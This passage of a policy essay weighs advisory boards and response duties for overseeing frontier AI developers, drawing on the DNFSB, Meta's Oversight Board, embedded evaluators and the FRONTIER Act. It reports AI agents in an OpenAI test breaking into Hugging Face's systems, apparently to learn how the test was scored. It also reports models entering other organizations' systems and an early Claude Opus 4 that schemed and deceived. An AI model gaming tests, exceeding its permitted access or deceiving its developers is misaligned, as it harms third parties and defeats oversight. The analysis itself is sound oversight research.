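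Critics can fairly object that voters would not know whom to blame for a bad appointment, and that party leaders may prefer allies to engineers. They could also object that the Secretary answers to an elected President, while board members would answer to nobody in particular. This objection is serious when officials can give orders, but much weaker when the Secretary is free to refuse the board's advice.

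Congress could deal with presidents who don't nominate anyone by having someone from a list of qualified people temporarily fill any seat left empty for 180 days. The DNFSB's law already has the National Academy of Sciences keep such a list to help the President choose members. Congress would have to write this into the statute because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents put acting officials into many empty posts, does not cover members of boards like this one. The temporary member would hold a public office without being chosen by the President or confirmed by the Senate, which would probably be unconstitutional if the board held more than advisory power.

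The recipient of the advice should not control the board's money. NASA pays for its own safety panel. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board gets a separate appropriation from Congress, which the Department of Energy cannot cut, though the White House can still propose a smaller one. Congress could instead let a board draw on a levy or another fixed source. It did this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose money comes from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. That funding was still not secure, because in November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve's losses left the bureau with nothing it could lawfully draw.

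Annual funding is also one of the main ways elected representatives supervise an agency. A board with guaranteed money could go on long after it had stopped being useful, as Sullivan thought his board had. Congress could guarantee the money for ten years at a time and then vote on whether to renew it.

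## A board that advises AI developers directly

The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board cannot make a private company reply to their advice, and no board of that kind advises frontier AI developers. A company can still promise to answer outsiders, as Meta did with a board it created. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators, who get more access than Meta's board has but have a much weaker right to a reply.

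### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook (now Meta) set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about which posts to remove. The board's members are outsiders, including law professors and a former prime minister of Denmark. Their rulings on individual posts are binding. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) explains that the company also applies a ruling to new posts with the same content.

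The Oversight Board's policy advice is not binding, but Meta has committed to answering each recommendation publicly within 60 days. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company can promise to carry out a recommendation fully or partly, study whether it is feasible, reply that it already does the work, or decline. The deadline was 30 days until February 2022, when a bylaw change gave Meta more time to write fuller answers.

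The Oversight Board's binding power covers very few decisions. People submitted 558,235 cases in 2024, and the Board decided 65, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Restoring one post takes Meta almost no effort, but a change to its rules can affect billions of users, and Meta kept the final say over rule changes.

The same report sorts the recommendations made since 2021 by what Meta had done about them.

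| Status on August 18, 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done or already does the work, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta declined after a feasibility study | 12 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

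The Oversight Board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or was already doing 74 percent of what the Board recommended. But published evidence shows full implementation of only 60 of the 315 recommendations in the table, or 19 percent, and full or partial implementation of 34 percent. The table's last category serves the same purpose as the NTSB's "unacceptable" grade, because it covers replies that answer a different question from the one the Board asked.

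Meta keeps its own tally on a different basis, marking a recommendation "complete" when it has done what its reply promised, even if that was only part of what the Oversight Board wanted. One example concerns CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook until Meta closed it in 2024. The Oversight Board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users to a replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, it wanted a list of those users and their waiting times, with at least 75 percent of them waiting three weeks or less. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share such a list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete.

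An outsider can spot this only because the Oversight Board wrote a test into the recommendation. Without one, Meta's claim that its work was "complete" would be hard to dispute. The tests are the part of Meta's system most worth copying, since they take little effort to write and don't depend on the company's cooperation.

Meta has also publicly answered recommendations from other advisers. After the Oversight Board asked for an outside review of how Meta had handled posts about Israel and Palestine, the consultancy BSR conducted one and made 21 recommendations. Meta (2025) reported its responses using the same categories it uses for the Oversight Board. It had committed to 10 recommendations, partly committed to four, agreed to study six and declined one.

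### Labels and fact-checkers

The Oversight Board's clearest success came in 2024. After reviewing an altered video of President Biden, it recommended that Meta label AI-made or altered posts, and Meta began doing so that May. The day after the ruling, Meta announced a plan to label AI images, so it was probably already working on labels. Labeling was also an easy change, because Meta could leave the posts up.

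The Oversight Board had much less influence over a decision that mattered to Meta's chief executive. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the US program in which outside organizations fact-checked posts. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which are written by users and appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. That April the Board called the change hasty. It made 17 recommendations about Meta's wider policy overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One asked Meta to assess how well Community Notes worked, and BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported that the Board wanted the results every six months. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

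Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice before taking Community Notes abroad. The Board replied that in some conditions Meta should wait until it had shown that it could prevent harm. Meta accepted the advice in part on June 5, 2026. AFP's *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports that on September 9 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela, and said it hoped they would end the need for fact-checkers there. AFP is one of the fact-checkers. The next day the Board's co-chairs objected publicly, but they could do little else.

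Meta published figures to show that Community Notes was succeeding in the United States, including 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026) pointed out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 notes per contributor. He acknowledged that any volunteer project has many inactive members, but the figures show little about whether the notes are fast or accurate enough, which the Oversight Board had asked Meta to find out.

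Other outsiders have doubted the whole arrangement. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports the digital rights campaigner Jan Penfrat's argument that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster and have the power to change how Meta's platforms work. That is a high standard, and the Oversight Board has won real improvements for users, such as clearer notices and a chance to avoid a first penalty. But Meta could make most of these changes without altering its business.

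### What content moderation has in common with model safety

Meta would like other companies to adopt the model. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) wrote on Meta's behalf that the Oversight Board could become a resource for the whole industry, and the Board plans to look more closely at AI products. In both content moderation and AI development, a company knows far more than its advisers, earns money from the activity they question, and can argue that outsiders underestimate the cost of a change.

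Most of the differences between Meta's Oversight Board and a frontier AI board would make the AI board's job harder. Users bring the Oversight Board hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, so it can find problems without Meta's help. Meta referred only eight of the 2024 cases. Nobody outside an AI company can complain about a model that the company is still training or using internally, so a board for AI developers would depend on access to the companies for nearly all its evidence, as the DNFSB does at weapons plants.

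Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a developer cannot get back copies of a model that people have downloaded, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. A reply within 60 days is of little use if the model is released on day 20, so an AI board would need the answer before the release. Meta's compromise of giving its board binding power over small decisions and an advisory role on large ones would not transfer easily either. Each release of a frontier model is a large decision, so a binding ruling would give the board a veto over the release.

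### Outside reviewers and directors

Developers have let outsiders test their models for several years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company began using independent tests before release with GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. The company selects the testers and decides which version they see and for how long.

In early 2026, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing anything.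 This is close to what the DNFSB does, except that a developer can drop out of the next round.

METR also investigates accidents. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published reports on the attack in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Outsiders could not have learned this from the damage at Hugging Face. METR is now investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Like the NTSB, METR starts from an accident, but it needs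 the company's permission to investigate, and no law obliges the company to answer.

Committees of company directors have more power but publish less. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, a power Congress has refused to give the DNFSB. But its members come from OpenAI's own foundation, and outsiders rarely learn what they advise. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can elect most of its directors, but they do not publish advice on particular models for management to answer.

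### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

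Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments. Two other evaluators are SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they review or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic still listed Accenture as an evaluator about a week after Tom's Guide reported the letter, and nothing obliged it to explain why. The nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money, which removes this conflict but leaves them dependent on donors.

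OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that places six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's part most resembles an outside review of a safety case. Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against the company's controls: that training does not encourage this behavior, that hard tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.

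The terms leave OpenAI with a great deal of control. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. It may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because a finding would embarrass it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to make the statement, Apollo can disclose that, which gives OpenAI a small duty to respond.

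Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one evaluator's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI provides computing power but no payment, approves the staff, and decides each request for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of a serious flaw in one. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, but the terms do not require the committee or OpenAI to reply.

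Transluce itself wrote that this access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right on the published terms, though a pilot could still lead to more.

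Employees may be the evaluators' best source, but OpenAI's have reason to be careful. In October the company fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear would matter even if OpenAI is right about the firings, because the DNFSB's inspectors could not do much at a plant whose operators were afraid to speak.

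### Two pieces of outside advice

OpenAI once voluntarily followed a process much like the advise-and-respond model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, in August 2025, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent, and published the three urgent ones it declined.

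The advice improved the evidence behind OpenAI's safety claim. OpenAI added a test of whether the model could troubleshoot laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test. It still concluded that even the altered model fell short of its "High" danger level, and it went ahead with the release. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the reviewers had told it to wait.

In 2025, Apollo did give Anthropic that sort of advice about an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other it had studied, and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) and replied that its own tests of early versions had found much the same. Anthropic blamed most of the behavior on the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which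 later training had reduced.

Anthropic then released the later version, relying mainly on its own tests. The card includes no second assessment by Apollo. The model changed after Apollo's advice but probably not because of it, and the warning does not seem to have delayed the launch. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the warning, but outsiders had to take its word that the fix had worked. A board that could reaffirm its advice, as the DNFSB can, might have obliged Anthropic to show that the fix had worked.

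### What a refusal would cost the company

Congress does not read a private developer's answers or control its budget. The earlier comparison of costs still applies, but a developer's main cost of complying is usually lost revenue.

Delaying a model's release is expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and a board recommends 30 more days of testing. Complying would cost the developer $300 million, not counting customers lost to rivals. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody makes trouble over a refusal, that trouble would have to cost more than $3 billion for complying to be the cheaper choice. Smaller requests, such as an extra test or a clearer warning, cost much less, so complying is easily the better choice, which fits both Meta's record and the gpt-oss review.

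Customers could supply some of the pressure. Businesses that buy cloud services already ask suppliers for an outside auditor's security report, and they could ask AI developers for a board's recommendations and the developers' replies. But customers mainly care about harm to themselves. For example, when agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that used ChatGPT to write its reports lost nothing.

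Investors are a weak substitute for Congress too. The studies of British companies found that shareholders forgave poor explanations while the shares did well, and investors are now putting large sums into AI. Insurers could charge more to a developer that ignored its advisers, but only if they cover AI claims and have a record of losses to set the price. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

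Staff seem to have had more influence. Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology, and his pledge on evaluators prompted Altman's. Skilled researchers can find another job quickly, so they risk less by objecting. Rivalry also helped, because OpenAI would have looked careless beside Anthropic if it had promised nothing. But rivals compare announcements more easily than contract terms, which may be why OpenAI could match the pledge in September and offer less in November.

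Lawsuits could do the most damage to a voluntary board's work. In the week OpenAI named its evaluators, California sued it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a board had warned OpenAI about such a risk and OpenAI had refused its advice, the refusal would be powerful evidence that the company knew. This gives developers a strong reason to follow specific advice, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep replies vague or avoid asking for written advice at all. A voluntary board would therefore probably get weaker questions and answers as lawsuits multiplied.

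### The companies' case for and against outside review

Anthropic and OpenAI both make good arguments for giving independent evaluators access. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see the secret material and give the public their conclusions. OpenAI argues that independent assessors find failures the company did not anticipate.

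The companies cite security and intellectual property as reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Some limits are clearly necessary, since a public report shouldn't include instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. But confidentiality doesn't justify silence about the advice. A developer could state that it accepts a recommendation and will finish the work by March without revealing how its model works.

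The objection that the science is immature has more force. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings in which researchers ran them. A developer might therefore have good grounds to reject a recommendation based on one alarming test. This is a reason not to give evaluators a veto, at least for now, but it doesn't count against a response duty, because a developer with good grounds can publish them for other researchers to check.

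Companies could take on a duty to answer recommendations by contract, without waiting for a law. A developer could promise its evaluators a written answer to each recommendation before the model's release, with a reason for every refusal, and let them publish the recommendations and the replies. The evaluators could sue over a broken promise while the contract lasted, but they couldn't make the company renew it. Meta's deadline for replying to its Oversight Board doubled within about a year of its first answers, and Meta later cut its progress reports from four a year to two, citing limited resources.

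## A board that advises the regulators of frontier AI

A developer that promises to answer its advisers can drop the promise whenever it wants. A board could advise the officials who oversee the companies, and Congress could require those officials to reply, as the Secretaries of Energy and Transportation must. But the Secretary of Energy can carry out any advice he accepts, because DOE owns the plants. In late 2026 no US official had that kind of control over frontier AI, so it is unclear whom the board would advise.

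### Who would have to answer

The closest thing to a federal regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests new models with the developers' consent. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the executive order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

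The government has some power over frontier AI. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) mentions recent federal action that affected access to Anthropic's newest models. But when officials improvise, a board can do little, because there is no settled procedure for it to criticize.

States have gone further. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that California's SB 53 is already in force and carries penalties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover related ground. A state could set up a board to advise the officials who enforce such a law, but a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, might soon leave that board with nobody to advise. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section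 Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as examples of what the bill targets.

California also considered two bills about outside reviewers. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both bills concern reviewers' work for companies, and neither was designed to make a state official answer a reviewer's advice.

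Most federal proposals give the main role to Commerce, so its Secretary is the most likely recipient of the board's advice. But a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy test them. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could have to answer an AI board as well as the one that advises on plutonium.

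### What the bills would make officials answer

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which had sections on CAISI and independent verification. They split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

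Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would each hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and would recommend any changes it thought necessary. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or intended to do about them. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response was enough, and by day 30 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a report including the opinion. A developer that skipped a step could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

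This is a response duty, and the verifier's opinion works much like the NTSB's grades. But it falls on the developer, which would have to publish the verifier's report, with redactions, and could keep private both its own reply and the verifier's opinion of that reply. Outsiders could therefore read the advice without learning whether the developer had taken it. In the DNFSB's procedure, by contrast, the reply is the most important thing the public gets.

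The bill requires less of officials. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model by emergency order. A final order must include written reasons, and the Secretary must publish it and send it to Congress within three days. But neither the referral clause nor the rules for issuing orders requires the Secretary to explain a decision not to act. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals, so some people outside the federal government would know about them.

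Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and only the Commerce Department could act on the report, by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The summary mentions no duty to reply to the evaluators.

An older law might require the Commerce Secretary to respond to some advice anyway. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry, and recommend changes. Under section 720 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency head who receives a GAO recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done or plans to do about it. GAO could already use this law to get an answer about how Commerce runs CAISI. But GAO's auditors are better placed to judge how an office is run than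 whether a model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act also provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking verifiers' licenses. Congress could add a sentence requiring the Under Secretary to answer the panels' advice publicly.

Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would give advice much more force. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk, the developer generally could not release the model without doing what the agency recommended, so the recommendations would in effect be orders. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

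Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The Commission may then investigate, and it has the power to restrict the model's sale. If it decides not to investigate, the article does not require it to publish its reasons.

### Proposals for an AI accident board

People have been proposing an NTSB for software for at least a decade. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in a 2016 article. Recent proposals differ mainly in what would happen after an investigation.

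Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research would give the investigators the most power. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write a safety case on national security before releasing a model. Any event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an "incident", and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency would then investigate and recommend changes, which every relevant developer would have to make.

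Ortega's agency would investigate incidents, as the NTSB does, and issue binding rules, as the FAA does. But Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that investigators would not belong to the department whose decisions they might have to criticize. Ortega's definition of an incident cleverly turns a safety case into a list of things to watch for. However, his scheme covers only models that the public can use, so it would probably have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

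Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training program, wrote a gentler proposal for Utah, which exempts some AI companies from state rules while it watches how their products work. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate failures together to prevent more of them, and companies in the program would pledge to publish the findings. Utah has some leverage, since a company that wants the exemption has a reason to sign the pledge. In StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, Sipics argued that regulators and the public watch how an organization responds when something goes wrong.

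Other proposals cover only reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary, partly confidential reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. According to PYMNTS, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill of June 2026 would make reporting compulsory within seven days and require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Such reports would help a board, which would otherwise have to rely on the press and leaks.

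*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a temporary commission to recommend what the government should do, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. The government did not have to answer that commission either. After it closed, its members set up a private organization and in December 2005 graded the government on the commission's 41 recommendations, giving five Fs and twelve Ds. A board without legal authority can therefore judge the replies to its advice, if its members are famous enough for reporters to cover the grades.

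### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government has already tried a similar board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security appointed its first members in early 2022. They were officials from several agencies and executives from technology and security companies, who served alongside their regular jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas, and nobody had a legal duty to answer it.

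The board's best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), examined how Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should already have retired. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, Microsoft corrected a blog post that had given a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, acknowledging that it had not found the evidence for that explanation.

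Microsoft answered the recommendations even though it had no duty to. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and that 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to it. But the federal government was a very large customer whose own email had been stolen, and Smith was testifying to Congress. A frontier developer would have less reason to cooperate like this if its mistake had harmed somebody else.

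The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than three years. Because it existed only by executive order, the Trump administration could dismiss its members in January 2025 without asking Congress. An AI board created by the White House could disappear the same way. Congress would have to pass a statute to prevent that, and even then seats could be left empty.

### A frontier release on the Board's timetable

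A board with the DNFSB's deadlines might not keep up with frontier AI. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling it out two days later.

Suppose an AI board had followed section 2286d of the U.S. Code and sent the Commerce Secretary a draft recommendation on September 1. After 30 days for comments, the board could have issued and published the final version on October 1. The Secretary's answer would then have been due 45 days later, on November 15. If the Secretary accepted the recommendation and published that decision the same day, the implementation plan would have been due 90 days later, on February 13, 2027, which is 165 days after the draft. The Secretary would then have had another year to finish the work. When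 the rollout began on September 3, the Secretary would still have had 28 days left to comment on the draft.

The problem is a little smaller than the two days suggest, because OpenAI had already said on August 7, as Reuters reported, that it could not rule out the Critical level. A well-informed board could have started then, but the comment period would have run until September 6, three days after the rollout began. OpenAI first released the model to selected customers and, according to Axios, limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The board would have had to judge those safeguards as well as the model.

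Some of the proposals in Congress have much shorter deadlines.

| Procedure | Time limits | Can the release go ahead in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| DNFSB recommendation | 30 days to comment, 45 to answer, 90 for a plan, then up to a year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, regular report | 14 days for the developer's reply, 7 for the verifier's opinion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent risk | 72 hours to refer, no limit for the Secretary's decision | Yes, until the Secretary issues an order |
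| Anthropic's draft bill, imminent risk | 72 hours to report | Yes, until a judge halts the model |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days for the review, plus up to 30 | Generally no, unless the government misses its deadline |

Under the FRONTIER Act's schedule, a report dated August 7 would have led to a reply by August 21 and an opinion by August 28, six days before the rollout. A report dated September 1 would have led to an opinion by September 22, nineteen days after the rollout.

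Shorter deadlines therefore help only if the board learns about the model early, and they have drawbacks. In the tritium case, the Secretary of Energy needed extensions on 30- and 45-day deadlines, even though DOE had studied the hazard for decades. A new AI office with a week to respond would probably give a vague answer. The 30-day public comment period would also have to be dropped or moved until after the decision, which would shut out independent researchers while their advice could still change it.

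The DNFSB's imminent-threat route would save time at the start because it skips the draft. An AI board could have sent the President a final recommendation on September 1, but he would have had no deadline for deciding. Accepting it would also have had less effect than accepting a DNFSB recommendation. The President can order DOE to shut a plant, but no licensing law would have let him stop OpenAI from releasing a model. He could only have asked the company not to, unless Congress had passed something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

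The two arrangements would work better together. If the Secretary had to accept or reject each referral within a few days and explain the decision to Congress, a refusal to use the emergency power would leave a record. The bill already requires the Secretary to notify committees of each order within three days, so a procedure for reporting to Congress exists.

The slow procedure suits advice about the rules better than advice about a particular model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the first requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would require a review at least once a year. Before one of those reviews, an AI board could recommend what Commerce should demand of any model that reaches a Critical level. A 165-day wait would be tolerable for that, and the rule would then be in place before the next such model appeared. However, an agency can decline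 to commit itself while it is writing a rule, as DOE did with the Board's advice on nuclear safety regulations, so an AI board would need to advise early.

The slow route would fail if models changed faster than the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. A board could answer a narrow question in that time. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, nearly as long as the Secretary of Energy gets to answer a recommendation.

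### How AI companies differ from weapons plants

When the Secretary of Energy accepts a recommendation, DOE can change its own buildings and instruct its own contractors. A Commerce Secretary who accepted one would have to get a private company to act, through a new rule or an emergency order that the company could challenge in court, so the advice could fail at one more stage. The FAA's record on NTSB recommendations gives some idea of how often this happens when advice is expensive to follow.

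Commerce does not build the models, so its officials would not be defending their own work as DOE's were in the tritium case. They would still feel some pressure from the industry, because the department also promotes American business. Fines could also be large enough to matter. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day for each violation. The maximum would cancel the revenue of a model that earns $10 million a day, while the $1 million penalty for ignoring the verifier's procedure would take a tenth of it. Willful defiance of an emergency order would also be a crime.

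The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem. The DNFSB could compare a calculated radiation dose with 25 rem, and it still argued with DOE for years about what the comparison proved. Khan, who analyzed a regulatory blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, notes that there are no accepted ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Its phrase "critical safety incident" reminds Khan of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had not settled which incidents must be reported.

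The FRONTIER Act does define a standard, but a loose one. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so on a simple reading the model passes easily. DOE's analysts would consider an accident with a 1 in 10 yearly chance too likely even for their "unlikely" category, which starts at 1 in 100. The Under Secretary could probably interpret the test more strictly, and a board could press for that.

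An advisory board could be useful even while standards are weak. A regulator that tried to enforce a test nobody trusted would lose in court, but a board could publish its reasons for thinking the test inadequate and get the regulator's reasons in return. The DNFSB's first recommendations were largely about standards too. But DOE could draw on decades of experience with reactors, while an AI board would be arguing about methods that researchers are still inventing, so officials would sometimes be right to refuse its advice.

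Secrecy would make the exchange harder to follow. The DNFSB's law exempts classified information from publication, but the board's disputes are mostly about fires, ventilation and earthquakes, which it can discuss openly. An AI board's most important findings might be instructions for an attack. The board would also handle trade secrets. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing those without legal authority, so Congress would have to spell out what the board could publish.

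The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and several other purposes, and requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction. Khan complained that similar categories in OpenAI's blueprint could "absorb almost anything". The bill lets certain officials dispute a redaction, but the Under Secretary decides the dispute. If the board advised the Under Secretary, the same official would decide how much of the board's evidence the public could see. Congress could have someone else decide these disputes, and could require the regulator to publish at least whether it accepted each recommendation and by what date it would act.

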